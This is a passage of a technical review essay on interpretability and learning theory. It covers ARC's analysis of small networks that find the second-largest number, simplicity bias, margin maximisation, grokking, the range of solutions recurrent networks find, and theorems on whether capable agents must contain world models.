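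Liu (2026), in *181-parameter transformer-like models for 10-digit addition*, met the same difficulty in a network that replaces attention with convolution, a weighted sum over neighbouring positions. This network would not qualify for AdderBoard. In theory, about ten parameters are enough, because weights of 1, 0.1 and 0.01 on the current column and the two below it estimate the carry well enough for 99.5% accuracy. Liu needed 181 in practice because training has trouble reaching weights that differ by factors of ten and some ReLU units can get stuck at zero. The trained network still ended up with weights in roughly that ratio. The result resembles the continuous "carry potential" that Wen and colleagues proposed for Qwen3-4B, a model millions of times larger.

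### Finding the second-largest number

AdderBoard measures only a network's size and accuracy. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, wants to know whether anyone can completely explain such a network. ARC's *AlgZoo* (January 2026) is a collection of test networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. ARC has spent the most time on the networks that read a list of numbers and output the position of the second largest.

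These networks are recurrent. They take one number at a time and update a set of hidden units, h, by the rule

new h = ReLU(W × old h + v × number).

After the last number, another matrix converts h into one logit for each position. With d hidden units and n numbers, the network has d + d² + dn parameters, which is 10 for two units and two numbers.

The second largest of two numbers is the smaller one, and ARC gives a hand-built network that always finds it. After the network reads x₀ and x₁, one unit holds ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and the other holds ReLU(x₀ − x₁). The first unit raises the logit for position 0 and lowers the logit for position 1, and the second does the reverse. For the numbers 3 and 5, the units hold 2 and 0, the logits are 2 and −2, and the network correctly chooses position 0.

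The trained network has the same pattern of signs but not exactly the same weights. When x₀ is positive, its units hold ReLU(x₁ − p·x₀) and ReLU(r·x₀ − x₁), where p is at most 1 and r is at least 1. If x₁ is well above or well below x₀, only one unit is active and the answer is right. If the numbers are close, both units are active and their errors have to cancel. Suppose p is 0.9, r is 1.1 and both units affect the logits equally. The logit for position 1 then exceeds the logit for position 0 by an amount proportional to

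(1.1x₀ − x₁) − (x₁ − 0.9x₀) = 2x₀ − 2x₁,

which is positive exactly when x₁ is smaller. If r were 1.12, the result would be 2.02x₀ − 2x₁, and the network would be wrong whenever x₁ was up to 1% larger than x₀.

Negative values of x₀ work in a similar way, so there are six regions, two of them with both units active. In those two regions of the trained network, the coefficients of x₀ and x₁ agree to about 1 part in 2,048. ARC used this to calculate an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. ARC calls this kind of calculation a mechanistic estimate because the accuracy is worked out from the weights. Estimating the accuracy as precisely by testing the network would have taken tens of thousands of examples.

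Subtracting two numbers is an obvious way to find which is smaller. The only unexpected feature is that training balanced the errors of two imperfect units instead of making each unit exact.

### Forty bits of surprise

ARC uses these estimates to define full understanding of a network. A network that works well is surprising, because most settings of its weights would work badly. If each answer were a coin toss, 1,000 right answers in a row would carry 1,000 bits of surprise. A good explanation accounts for all of this surprise with a short list of facts about the weights. ARC adds the surprise of those facts to any surprise that remains once they are known. The explanation is complete if the total does not exceed the bits of optimisation used to select the network. The sum for the 10-parameter network is as follows.

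| What ARC checked | Bits |
|---|---|
| The sign of each of the 10 weights | 10 |
| Whether each of the 4 weights in W is larger or smaller than 1 in size | 4 |
| Which coefficient is larger in each of the 4 regions with one active unit | 4 |
| That the coefficients agree to 1 part in 2,048 in the other 2 regions | 22 |
| Surprise that remains | About 0 |
| Total | About 40 |

A fact that was equally likely to be true or false counts as one bit, and a match to 1 part in 2,048 counts as 11. ARC considers 40 bits a plausible match for the amount of optimisation, since training probably had to optimise the coefficients in the last two regions to make them agree.

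The 32-parameter network has four hidden units, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. An explanation that checked every region separately would already be too long, so ARC used approximate symmetries in the weights to treat many regions together. The resulting estimates are about as efficient as testing on random examples, and ARC thinks it "more-or-less" understands the network, though with less confidence than before. Using this analysis, ARC built a version by hand that is 99.99% accurate.

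### The 432-parameter network

The next network has 16 hidden units, takes ten numbers as input and is 95.3% accurate. The approach stops working here because the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps, so ARC looked for meaningful quantities in the hidden units instead.

Units 2 and 4 form a small circuit that almost ignores the others. Unit 2 holds the largest number seen before the latest one, and unit 4 holds the amount by which the latest number raised that maximum. After the numbers 3 and 7, they hold 3 and 4. If the next number is 5, unit 2 takes the sum of both, 7, and unit 4 becomes ReLU(5 − 7), or zero. (Both start from zero, so negative numbers never count as a maximum.)

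Three more units build on this pair. Unit 7 holds the maximum of all the numbers so far, minus the latest number. Units 6 and 1 hold the same thing, except that unit 6's maximum leaves out the second-latest number and unit 1's leaves out the third-latest. ARC calls these features "leave-one-out maxima". They are useful because leaving out a number changes the maximum only if that number is the largest. For the list 4, 9, 6, leaving out each number in turn gives maxima of 9, 6 and 9. The second maximum differs from the others, which shows that the largest number is in second place, and its value, 6, is the second-largest number.

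An engineer would probably keep the two largest numbers and their positions, and update them as each new number arrived. A less obvious approach is to compute the leave-one-out maxima, which are the largest numbers that remain when each input is left out in turn. ARC showed that this approach works when it hand-built a network with 22 hidden units that computes all ten maxima and is 99% accurate.

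ARC still says it does not understand the trained network. The features account for five of the 16 units, and most of the other 11 have dense connections that do not separate into neat circuits. The hand-built network has more units, and ARC could not match most of the trained network's units to them. The descriptions are also approximate, and their errors matter more as the units become more complex. Most importantly, ARC could not use what it knew to estimate the network's accuracy well.

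In the comments on ARC's post, one reader found that a simple formula closely fits four of the units, including unit 8, which ARC had not explained. The formula uses the largest and second-largest numbers so far, with coefficients that depend on how long ago the largest came. Another reader set every input except the two largest to zero, and the network became 100% accurate, so its mistakes seem to come from interference by the other eight numbers. This reader also found that the hidden units trace a spiral as the steps go by, and that the output weights turn the angle on the spiral into a position. A smaller shift, about a quarter of the size, helps distinguish the largest number from the second largest.

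The spiral is another case of a network representing an ordered quantity by an angle, although the evidence so far is informal. Someone asked in a reply whether the account could yield a mechanistic estimate, one that deduces such patterns from the weights instead of observing them. The second reader then noticed that the set of active units stays fairly stable after the network receives a large number, so a single linear map can replace many steps. That should make an estimate easier, but the thread does not contain one.

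### Objections to ARC's criterion

The hand-built network's 99% accuracy does not show that the trained network works by the same method, though many researchers would have found it persuasive enough to stop there. ARC's test is usefully demanding because an explanation has to predict the accuracy from the trained weights, and therefore account for the 11 awkward units.

The test is hard to apply, however, because nobody has measured the optimisation. ARC uses the number of bits in the weights as an upper limit. At 32 bits per weight, the limit for the smallest network is 320 bits, eight times the surprise of ARC's explanation, so an explanation with much more surprise would also fall below it. A tighter figure would depend on the choice of baseline, as does every measure of optimisation in bits.

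The other side of the comparison depends on how the bits are counted. In the 10-parameter network, when x₀ is positive and only the second unit is active, the logits differ by a multiple of r·x₀ − x₁, so knowing that r is at least 1 is enough to tell which coefficient is larger. The same is true of the other three regions with one active unit. ARC's four bits for those comparisons therefore duplicate the four it counted for the sizes of the weights, and the total could be 36. Four bits make little difference here, but a larger network would involve many more such choices about counting.

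ARC's explanations also cover only average performance on lists of random numbers drawn from a bell curve. A network could behave quite differently on other lists without affecting the estimate.

The most serious objection is that an algorithm could pass the test without helping people understand the network's method. For example, an algorithm might eventually estimate the accuracy of the 432-parameter network perfectly without showing how the network finds the second-largest number. ARC describes its own account of the 10-parameter network as "brute force", since it checks the regions one by one, and says that its wider approach is "ambitious" and "mechanistic" but perhaps not "interpretability". The five units that ARC could describe are better evidence of whether training found a strange method or a textbook one than a perfect accuracy estimate would be.

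ARC now puts more effort into an easier target, estimating a network's accuracy at least as well as random testing does with the same amount of computation. It has publicly challenged people to do this for the 432-parameter network. Because one estimate could be close by luck, ARC asks entrants to add noise to the weights and average the error over many altered copies. ARC would consider success a major research breakthrough.

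## Which of the possible solutions does training select?

AdderBoard's entrants showed that a transformer can implement much smaller solutions than training has found. On almost any task, many different networks fit the training data, so the data alone can't determine which one training produces.

Even a tiny task can have an enormous number of solutions that fit the training data. Suppose a network reads seven bits and answers 0 or 1. There are 128 possible inputs. If the training set contains 64 of them, there are 2^64 ways to answer the rest, or about 18 billion billion. A learner that picked one of these at random would do no better than guessing on the inputs it had not seen. Trained networks often do far better, so something other than the training data must favour some solutions over others.

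### A bias towards short descriptions

One possible answer is that training tends to pick functions with short descriptions, which is called simplicity bias. The idea comes from what happens when a computer runs random bits as a program. An output that a 10-bit program can produce has at least a 1 in 1,024 chance of appearing, while an output whose shortest program has 30 bits has a chance of roughly one in a billion. The length of an output's shortest program is its Kolmogorov complexity, K.

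Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, derived a weaker version of this rule for systems that are not general-purpose computers. If the inputs are random, the probability of an output x is roughly at most

2^(−aK(x) − b),

where a and b depend on the system but not on the output. When a is 1, each extra bit of description halves the limit. No program can calculate K for every output, so in practice K is an estimate based on how well a compression algorithm shrinks the output.

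The bound holds because a system's rules can be used to describe its outputs. Anyone who knows the rules can list all the outputs with their probabilities and give the common ones short code names. An output that a quarter of the inputs produce needs a name of about two bits. The rules plus the name completely describe the output, so if the rules are simple, every common output must have a short description, and any output without one must be rare.

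The bound applies to nonlinear systems that have many outputs but far more inputs, and whose rules are simple compared with their outputs. The system must also produce few outputs like the digits of π, which a short program can generate but a compression algorithm can't shrink. Dingle and colleagues found the predicted pattern in models of RNA folding, daily biological rhythms, financial trading and plant growth. In the RNA model, fewer than 0.1% of the possible shapes accounted for half of all sequences. A system built from a large random matrix also had a few very common outputs, but they were not especially simple. This fits the theory, because a random matrix needs a long description. *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity* adds protein structures and deep neural networks to the list of systems that show the bias.

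The bound is only an upper limit, so a simple output can still be rare. Complex outputs can together be more common than simple ones, because there are so many more of them.

### Testing the bias in neural networks

For a neural network, the random input is a set of weights and the output is the function the network computes. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) drew random weights 100 million times for a network on the seven-bit task described above. They wrote each resulting function as a string of 128 answers and estimated the string's complexity. Simple functions appeared far more often than complex ones.

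Earlier researchers had reported the same bias but could not change its strength, so some other property of the networks might have explained their success on new inputs. Mingard and colleagues weakened the bias by using the S-shaped activation function tanh and drawing the starting weights from a wider range. They trained networks on 64 inputs and tested them on the other 64. Networks with the weaker bias made many more mistakes when the target function was simple, but all the networks did badly when it was very complex.

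A small change in the bias matters because the number of functions grows quickly with complexity. About 2^K functions have descriptions of K bits, so there are roughly a thousand at 10 bits and a million at 20. If each function's probability is proportional to 2^(−K), the two effects cancel, and a random network is equally likely to have any level of complexity. If the bias is slightly weaker, with probability proportional to 2^(−0.8K), the total probability of each level is proportional to 2^(0.2K), which is 1,024 times larger at 60 bits than at 10. In the most weakly biased networks, the simplest functions were about 10^25 times more likely than the average function, but most of the networks still computed complex functions.

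Mingard and colleagues also predicted how complex the functions found by training would be, without using any trained networks. For each level of complexity, they multiplied the share of random networks at that level by the chance that the most accurate functions at that level would fit a random training set. For example, a function that is wrong on 10% of inputs has about a 1 in 850 chance of fitting 64 examples. The predictions closely matched the results, whether the bias was strong or weak. This is better evidence than the difference in accuracy alone, because widening the range of starting weights could affect training in other ways.

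On this task, gradient descent behaved approximately as if it had drawn random networks until one fitted the training set. Optimisation pressure in bits is therefore unusually meaningful here, since it depends only on the share of random networks that fit.

Experiments on standard sets of labelled images gave similar but less direct results, because the networks were too large for the full prediction. Widening the range of starting weights again made random networks more complex and trained networks less accurate. Mingard and colleagues set out to explain why large networks generalise at all, not why one generalises better than another. They expect the optimiser to add its own biases, and think these probably matter a great deal in large language models.

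### Simple for a network, simple for a person

A description that is short by this measure may not seem simple to a person. The two can differ greatly, as with the digits of π, which a person can specify with one symbol but a compression algorithm rates as close to random. People also find familiar operations simpler, whereas an untrained network is no more familiar with addition than with modular multiplication.

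Simplicity bias also concerns which function a network computes, not how it computes it. A table of sums, the programmer's rule of subtracting p and the Clock method all give the same answer to every addition problem modulo p, so they compute the same function, which has a single complexity. The bias might help to explain why a network gets unseen sums right, but the results from the seven-bit task can't explain why it uses circles to do so; that explanation has to involve the weights.

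### Why the largest margin produces waves

*Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) gave such an explanation for modular addition. The margin for one sum is the right answer's logit minus the highest logit among the wrong answers. A network's margin is its smallest margin on any sum.

They studied networks with one hidden layer, in which each unit adds a weight for a to a weight for b, squares the total, and multiplies it by a weight for each answer c:

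(u_a + v_b)² × w_c.

Doubling every weight multiplies the logits by eight, so a fair comparison of margins must keep the overall size of the weights fixed. According to an earlier theorem, as the penalty on large weights shrinks towards zero, the network with the lowest possible loss approaches the largest margin possible for weights of a given overall size. Morwani and colleagues therefore asked which weights give the largest margin. Their proof has four main steps.

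1. They replace the smallest margin with an average over all the sums, and the highest wrong logit with the average wrong logit. Each unit's contribution can then be calculated separately.
2. Squaring gives u_a² + v_b² + 2u_a·v_b. Only the last term depends on both numbers, so only that term raises the average margin. A Fourier transform turns each unit's contribution into a sum over frequencies. Each frequency contributes the product of its strengths in u, v and w.
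3. With the total size fixed, it is best to put everything into one frequency. If each strength is 1 at a single frequency, the product is 1. Splitting the same total evenly between two frequencies makes each strength 0.71, and the two products add up to only 0.71.
4. They combine units of every frequency. For p = 113, there are 56 frequencies. If all have equal weight, the right answer scores 56 and every wrong answer scores −0.5. Since all the wrong answers tie and every sum has the same margin, the averages in the first step equal the worst cases. No network can have a larger worst-case margin than the best average, so this one has the largest margin possible.

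The theorem states that in any network with the largest margin, each unit uses a single frequency and every frequency appears in at least one unit. Morwani and colleagues constructed a network that fits all the sums without such waves, but its margin is smaller.

The proof makes strong assumptions. The units must square their inputs and have no biases, there must be at least 4(p − 1) of them, and the training set must contain every possible sum. The theorem describes the best network but does not prove that gradient descent will reach it. In experiments, trained networks of this kind did approach the predicted margin, and nearly all of each unit's weight pattern lay at one frequency. For ReLU networks with an ordinary penalty on the weights, the share at one frequency was around 90%.

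The measure of size is another special choice. It adds up the cubes of the units' sizes, while ordinary weight decay adds up the squares. Eight units, each half the size of the original, can replace one unit and together produce the same output. This leaves the sum of cubes unchanged but doubles the sum of squares, so an ordinary penalty would favour fewer units in such a network. Something similar may help explain why the transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied used only five of the 56 frequencies, which the theorem does not predict. However, the plain one-layer MLPs that McCracken and colleagues trained did learn every frequency.

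The theorem mainly explains the waves that Nanda and colleagues had already found. But it also gave an exact value for the margin and a complete list of frequencies, which Morwani and colleagues could check in new networks.

They proved related results for other tasks. For groups such as S₅, each unit's weights come from a single representation. This fits the structure Chughtai and colleagues reported in the weights, but it does not show that the network multiplies matrices.

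Knowing which solution a network reaches does not explain how training gets there. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) examines how a similar network with squared units changes during training and predicts that it learns waves one at a time, with slow stretches in between. It still treats the precise reason such waves emerge as an open problem. Simon and colleagues are optimistic about a general theory of training, but they expect it to predict coarse statistics and to fail in many small, handcrafted cases. Most of the mechanisms researchers fully understand come from such cases.

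### Why networks abandon memorised answers

In grokking, a network memorises its training examples and only later becomes accurate on others. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* that the network contains two circuits in the meantime, one that memorises and one that generalises. A circuit is more efficient if it produces equally large logits with smaller weights, which is similar to having a large margin for a given weight size.

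Once all the training answers are right, larger logits still reduce the loss because they make the answers more confident. Weight decay counteracts this by shrinking the weights. The network can get larger logits from smaller weights by strengthening the more efficient circuit and weakening the other. Grokking therefore needs a generalising circuit that is more efficient than the memorising one but slower to learn. In a simple simulation of these conditions, accuracy on new examples rose late. It never rose when the generalising circuit was less efficient, and it rose immediately when both circuits developed at the same speed.

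The size of the training set determines which circuit is more efficient. A circuit that works for all sums needs no changes when the training set grows, but a memorising circuit has to store every new example. Suppose the general circuit always needs weights of size 30 to reach a certain logit, while the memorising circuit needs 20 for 500 sums and 40 for 3,000. Memorising is then more efficient for 500 sums and less efficient for 3,000. The two circuits are equally efficient at some size in between, which Varma and colleagues call the critical dataset size.

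They checked this by training networks on random answers, which can only be memorised, and comparing them with networks that relied almost entirely on the circle method. Only the memorising networks needed larger weights as the dataset grew. The random seed also made a considerable difference, perhaps because some sets of frequencies are more efficient than others.

The theory's best support comes from effects that Varma and colleagues predicted before looking for them. If a network that has grokked continues training on a small part of its data, memorising becomes more efficient than the general method, so the network should lose that method. They called this "ungrokking" and observed it on modular addition and several other tasks. Accuracy fell sharply once the dataset was small enough. As the theory also predicted, the final accuracy did not depend on the strength of weight decay.

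Near the critical size, the two circuits might coexist. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 of the 12,769 possible sums, and at least six ended with intermediate accuracy on the remaining sums, including one that reached 83%. This is weaker evidence, because one circuit dominating completely every time would also have been consistent with the theory.

Grokking can happen without weight decay, though more slowly, so weight decay is not the full explanation. Varma and colleagues suggest that gradient descent also tends towards efficient circuits. They do not explain why the general method takes longer to learn, or why the delay grows so steeply as the training set shrinks.

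### Steering training to a textbook algorithm

The architecture can make a familiar algorithm the easiest one to learn. Bellman–Ford, a standard method for finding shortest paths, estimates the distance from the start to every place in a road network. It then repeatedly replaces each place's estimate with the smallest sum of a neighbour's estimate and the length of the road from that neighbour. If C is 7 km from the start by a direct road, but B is 4 km from the start and 2 km from C, the estimate for C falls from 7 to 6.

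A graph neural network works in a similar way, because each point in the graph combines information from its neighbours. In *MINAR*, He, Jenne and colleagues (2026) trained a two-layer network that took the minimum over neighbours, so it only had to learn what to take the minimum of. They penalised non-zero weights and used a small, carefully chosen training set. Nerem and colleagues (2025) had proved that a network trained to a low enough loss under such conditions must implement Bellman–Ford.

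To find the mechanism, He and colleagues corrupted the input by setting all the road lengths to zero and marking every point except the true start as a start. They estimated how much each connection between neurons contributed to the resulting change in the answer, and assembled the most important connections into complete paths. Out of 18,240 connections, they recovered a circuit of 10 parameters that matched the one Nerem and colleagues had predicted. The theory came before the circuit was found, unlike the explanation of waves in modular addition. But the researchers had designed the architecture, the penalty and the data to favour this algorithm, so the result is weak evidence of what training would find without such help.

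The whole network was accurate on new graphs long before the 10-parameter circuit was accurate on its own, and training seemed to produce that circuit by paring down a larger one. A network can therefore generalise before it becomes simple, which complicates accounts that treat the two as a single step.

When He and colleagues trained a network on shortest paths and breadth-first search together, it learned a shortcut instead of two textbook algorithms. Breadth-first search finds which points can be reached from the start, and the network computed this from the distances it had already calculated. A programmer who needed both answers might well do the same, but probably wouldn't call this breadth-first search.

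### One solution or several

Recurrent networks provide evidence on how much the result of training varies. Neuroscientists train them on simple laboratory tasks to get ideas about how brains might work, so it matters to them whether every network finds the same method.

Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021), in *Charting and Navigating the Space of Solutions for Recurrent Neural Networks*, first studied a network of two units, which had to move from one state to another in a fixed time. Among 10,000 trained copies, some settled near the target, some cycled past it repeatedly, and others passed through it once and faded away. All solved the task because the loss measured the state only at one moment.

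They then trained 400 networks on each of three harder tasks. In one task, a network receives two pulses, 20 to 50 time steps apart, and has to produce a third after the same interval. Some networks effectively counted down from the longest interval and used the second pulse to jump back to an earlier point in the count. If the second pulse was too late, they responded before it came. Others cycled through a nearly closed loop of activations while they waited. The two kinds of network behaved differently only on intervals they had not trained on.

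For each of the first three tasks, the 400 networks fell into a handful of types. The architecture changed how common each type was. A type that appeared in none of the 400 basic networks was the most common among networks with gated units, which control how much of their previous state they keep. On a fourth task, in which the network had to add up one of two signals depending on the context, the networks differed only in degree and did not form distinct types.

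*Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Qian and Pehlevan, 2026) reports that networks trained on the same task often converge on effectively the same solution, typically one that settles into a few stable states. Qian and Pehlevan then trained more networks, penalising activations that a linear formula could predict from those of the ordinary networks. This produced different solutions, some of which did better on difficult or unfamiliar inputs.

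The two studies' findings are more compatible than they seem. Turner and colleagues attribute the variety they found partly to their choice of tasks and partly to testing networks on unexpected inputs. The earlier study, which found nearly universal solutions, used other tasks and no such tests. The results with the penalty show that convergence is weak evidence that a task has only one good solution, because ordinary training may keep missing the others. Penalising similarity to the usual solution is a promising way to find non-obvious ones, and it doesn't require describing them in advance.

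### Programs and competing circuits

Some researchers see these results as signs that deep learning is a practical form of program synthesis, the search for a program that would produce the observed data. The theoretical ideal is Solomonoff induction, which considers every program consistent with the data and gives shorter ones more weight, but no computer can carry it out. They hypothesise that training still arrives at similar solutions, made of small reusable parts. The circles in grokked networks fit this description, as do image classifiers that detect cars by combining detectors for wheels and windows.

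Mingard and colleagues also see a possible link between simplicity bias and Solomonoff induction. But most of the evidence for program-like mechanisms comes from networks that researchers have understood, and these may be unusually tidy. Nobody has explained how small changes to continuous weights could amount to an efficient search for programs, or given a general definition of the program inside a network. Even if the hypothesis is right, the shortest program written in a network's own operations could be very different from the one an engineer would write.

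A related idea is that circuits compete during training, which acts as a kind of natural selection. One example is the efficiency account of grokking, in which the general circuit gains strength as the memorising circuit loses it. However, gradient descent updates individual weights rather than whole circuits, and one weight can belong to several circuits.

*Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, 2026) argues that the main difficulty with "circuit Darwinism" is defining a circuit and its environment. Different definitions lead to very different predictions, and the obvious ones don't seem consistent. CarolusRenniusVitellius had previously regarded these definitions as details to settle later.

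The objection weakens the work on grokking less than it weakens the general picture. For modular addition, researchers can identify the general circuit by its frequencies and produce a purely memorising network by training it on random answers, so the two competitors are reasonably well defined, which is often not the case in larger networks. He and colleagues trained one graph network on seven algorithms and found that it used the same components for related tasks. Strengthening those components for one algorithm would also change the others, so it is unclear whether the competitors are the algorithms, the components or something else. CarolusRenniusVitellius suggests looking for parts of a network that training strengthens or removes together and defining circuits as those groups.

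## What does success at a task force a network to contain?

Predictions about what training will find depend on the architecture, the optimiser and the definition of a circuit. Some theorists instead try to prove what any system that does well at a task must contain. Such a proof would cover strange mechanisms as well as familiar ones, because it would assume nothing about how the system works.

### The parts of a selection theorem

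*Selection Theorems* (Wentworth, 2021) gave these results their name. A selection theorem shows that anything that survives a particular selection pressure, such as natural selection or training, in a particular class of environments must have a certain property.

Coherence theorems are the usual example. Suppose a trader prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a penny for each swap to a fruit they prefer. Starting with a cherry, the trader pays to swap it for a banana, then an apple, then a cherry, and ends up with the same fruit and three pennies less. The pressure is competition for money in environments that offer such trades. The constraint is that a strategy must act as if it maximised expected utility, the average value of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities, if no other strategy beats it.

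*Understanding Selection Theorems* points out that this theorem assumes a resource such as money instead of deriving one, and that it treats every action as a bet. The theorem's conclusion also concerns only behaviour, so a trader could satisfy it by following a long list of rules without calculating a utility. It is an open question whether agent-like behaviour requires an agent-like architecture.

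Wentworth wants stronger theorems partly because researchers have to redo much of their interpretability work for each new network. Under this proposal, researchers would find an understandable structure in one network and use a theorem to work backwards to what in the data or architecture selected for it. They could then use the same theorem to predict the corresponding structure in other networks, even ones with a different architecture.

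Fu and colleagues' work on number embeddings followed roughly this pattern without a theorem. They attributed the periods shared by language models to the use of base ten, then tried other bases. The expected remainders appeared in base 15 but not in base 16. A theorem would have to explain when the forward step fails. Wentworth acknowledged that the theorems the proposal needs did not yet exist.

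### A regulator that models nothing

People often summarise Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem (1970) as the claim that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) explains that the proof shows only that, under several strong assumptions, a regulator that makes its environment as predictable as possible must always take the same action in the same situation. Conant and Ashby interpreted this fixed rule as a model, but the rule may prescribe the same action in every situation.

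For example, suppose the water level in a tank depends on the weather unless the tank's lid is shut. A regulator that always keeps the lid shut controls the level perfectly without any information about the weather. Wentworth's repaired version, the "gooder regulator theorem", avoids this by requiring the regulator to handle a variety of tasks, so it has to retain whatever information those tasks may require.

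Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that an agent that does well under a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned a causal model, which includes what causes what. Suppose smoke and a fire alarm always occur together, and then someone starts testing the alarm by hand. An agent needs to know that smoke causes the alarm, and not just that the two occur together, to tell that a test is no reason to fetch an extinguisher.

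### Goals that take many steps

Richens and colleagues (2025) kept the environment fixed and varied the goals instead. Their theorem has three premises.

1. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can see which one it is in. Each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
2. The goals are sequences of up to n steps, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such sequences.
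3. For every goal of this kind, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If δ is 0.1, the agent falls at most 10% short.

The conclusion is that anyone who can give the agent goals and watch its choices can estimate the probability P of any transition, with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

If P is 0.7 and δ is 0.1, the limit is 0.068 for goals of 101 steps and 0.0068 for goals of 10,001 steps. Agents that can pursue longer goals must therefore contain more accurate information about their environment. The theorem applies to any architecture or training method, but its original form covers only agents that do not choose at random.

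### Reading a probability from choices

To see how the estimate works, suppose a robot has a lever that opens a hatch with probability 0.7. An experimenter wants to know this probability but can only give the robot goals. For each goal, the robot chooses a red or blue button to press, then pulls the lever ten times. It succeeds if it pressed red and the hatch opens at most r times, or if it pressed blue and the hatch opens more than r times.

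| r | Chance of success with red | Chance of success with blue | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Blue |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Blue |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Red |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Red |

A robot that always makes the better choice switches from blue to red at r = 7. From this switch, the experimenter can work out that the hatch opens with a probability between about 0.65 and 0.74, without watching the hatch or having the robot state a probability. With 100 pulls, the switch would narrow the range to a width of about 0.01.

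A less competent robot's choices give a less precise estimate, but still an informative one. If its chance of success may fall 40% short of the best possible, it can choose wrongly at r = 7, since 38% is more than six-tenths of 62%. It must still choose correctly at r = 6 and r = 8.

The experimenter can also estimate the probability from an agent that chooses at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to such agents, as long as they fall less than 50% short of the best chance. In the example, a robot that falls at most 10% short must press blue at least 78% of the time at r = 6 and red at least 74% of the time at r = 7. The experimenter can therefore find where the robot switches from mostly blue to mostly red by repeating each goal and counting the presses.

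### Where the theorem does not apply

Richens and colleagues prove that the result fails in general for agents that pursue only immediate goals. Suppose a robot has to open the hatch immediately and can choose between two levers. It picks the better lever whether the levers' probabilities of opening it are 0.7 and 0.6 or 0.7 and 0.1, so its choice shows which lever is better but puts no useful limit on either probability. This also helps explain how a constant rule can satisfy the good regulator theorem.

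An agent could also do well without knowing whether a rare transition ever happens. For a transition with a probability of 0.001, the limit on the error with a perfect agent and goals of 101 steps is about 0.0045, more than four times the probability itself.

Real agents are unlikely to meet the third premise, because they can be very good at some goals and hopeless at others. Richens and colleagues tested this case in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. At every depth they tried, their agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing. A simplified version of their procedure still recovered the transition probabilities. Its average error was low and fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n. This is encouraging, but the environment was far smaller than anything a language model deals with.

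### When the agent has to remember

Most real agents cannot see the full state of their environment. Theorists have known for decades that such an agent can act optimally by tracking how likely each hidden state is, but this doesn't rule out other ways to succeed. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves that some form of predictive memory is necessary.

In Nayebi's setting, an agent bets on whether a sequence of actions will lead to a certain observation. The main premise is that the agent's average shortfall over many bets is small, so it may still do badly on some. The bets must also include enough cases where the answer is clear, because an agent that guesses loses almost nothing when the two outcomes are almost equally likely.

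Suppose a robot reaches one of two junctions that look identical and has to bet on whether turning left will lead to its charger. The probability that it will is 0.9 if the robot came past the kitchen and 0.1 if it came past the office. If the robot's memory is the same in both cases, it must bet the same way in both, or with the same probabilities if it bets at random. When it bets on the less likely outcome, it wins 10% of the time instead of 90%, a shortfall of 89% relative to the better bet. If the two routes are equally common, its average shortfall is at least 44% however it bets. Any agent that does much better must therefore remember something that distinguishes the routes.

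These even-odds bets show that the agent has made a distinction, but not how precise its predictions are. For example, Nayebi constructs two environments in which the probabilities differ but the best bet is always the same. Letting the agent choose between a bet and a lottery with a known chance of winning solves this problem. If the agent prefers the bet to a 60% lottery but not to a 70% one, it treats the bet's chance of winning as somewhere between the two.

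These tests can reveal what an agent predicts will happen if it takes an action, but Nayebi also shows that they cannot generally reveal what would have happened in the same case under another action. For example, we can know that two medicines each cure half of all patients without knowing whether a patient cured by one would have been cured by the other.

### Recoverable is not the same as readable

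The main objection to using these theorems for interpretability is that they show only that someone can recover a model from an agent's behaviour. The model doesn't have to be in one place inside the network, and nothing in the network has to look like a probability. Richens and colleagues accept this, and claim only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

The conclusion of the proof by Richens and colleagues requires so little that a lookup table could satisfy it. Nayebi notes that the proof uses a number of goals proportional to n times the number of actions times the square of the number of states. For 20 states, five actions and n = 50, that is on the order of 100,000 goals. An engineer could store the right first choice for each goal in about 12 kilobytes. The experimenter could then recover the transition probabilities from the table, although the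 agent would only be looking up answers.

Similarly, we can't infer from a network's success at modular addition whether it uses a lookup table or the Clock algorithm. These theorems constrain what a strange mechanism must compute, but not how the mechanism computes it.

One reply is that a general agent can't rely on a table. Cifuentes points out that the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with their depth. A quantity such as 2 to the power of 2ⁿ has 309 digits at n = 10, so an agent that handles every goal must calculate its choices from something more compact. This is a strong argument against tables, but many compact methods are possible. Simplicity bias might favour some of them, though nobody has combined it with these theorems to predict a particular mechanism.

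Richens and colleagues also argue that recovery from behaviour has an advantage over probes. A probe is trained on a network's activations, so some of the knowledge it finds may be in the probe itself, a problem that Sutter and colleagues demonstrated with very flexible maps. The recovery procedure is the same for every agent and learns nothing from the environment, so what it finds must come from the agent's choices. The procedure also works when a company keeps its model's weights private.

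A network's choices depend on its activations, so the information must be somewhere in those activations. Richens and colleagues regard this as theoretical support for researchers who look for world models inside networks. The support is limited, because the information might be spread over the network's responses to thousands of different goals. In the Sokoban agent that Bush and colleagues studied, however, simple linear probes were enough to read the planned route, and the theorems don't explain why it was so easy to read.

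Nayebi comes closest to a result about internal form. If two agents do almost perfectly on the same bets, and neither remembers more than those bets require, their memories must be the same except for a reversible relabelling, so anyone who knew the state of one could work out the state of the other. But the relabelling can be as complicated as a cipher, and even a simple one can mislead researchers. In Nguyen's multiplication network, the waves became visible only when the numbers were put in order of their discrete logarithms.

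### Changing goals and modular circuits

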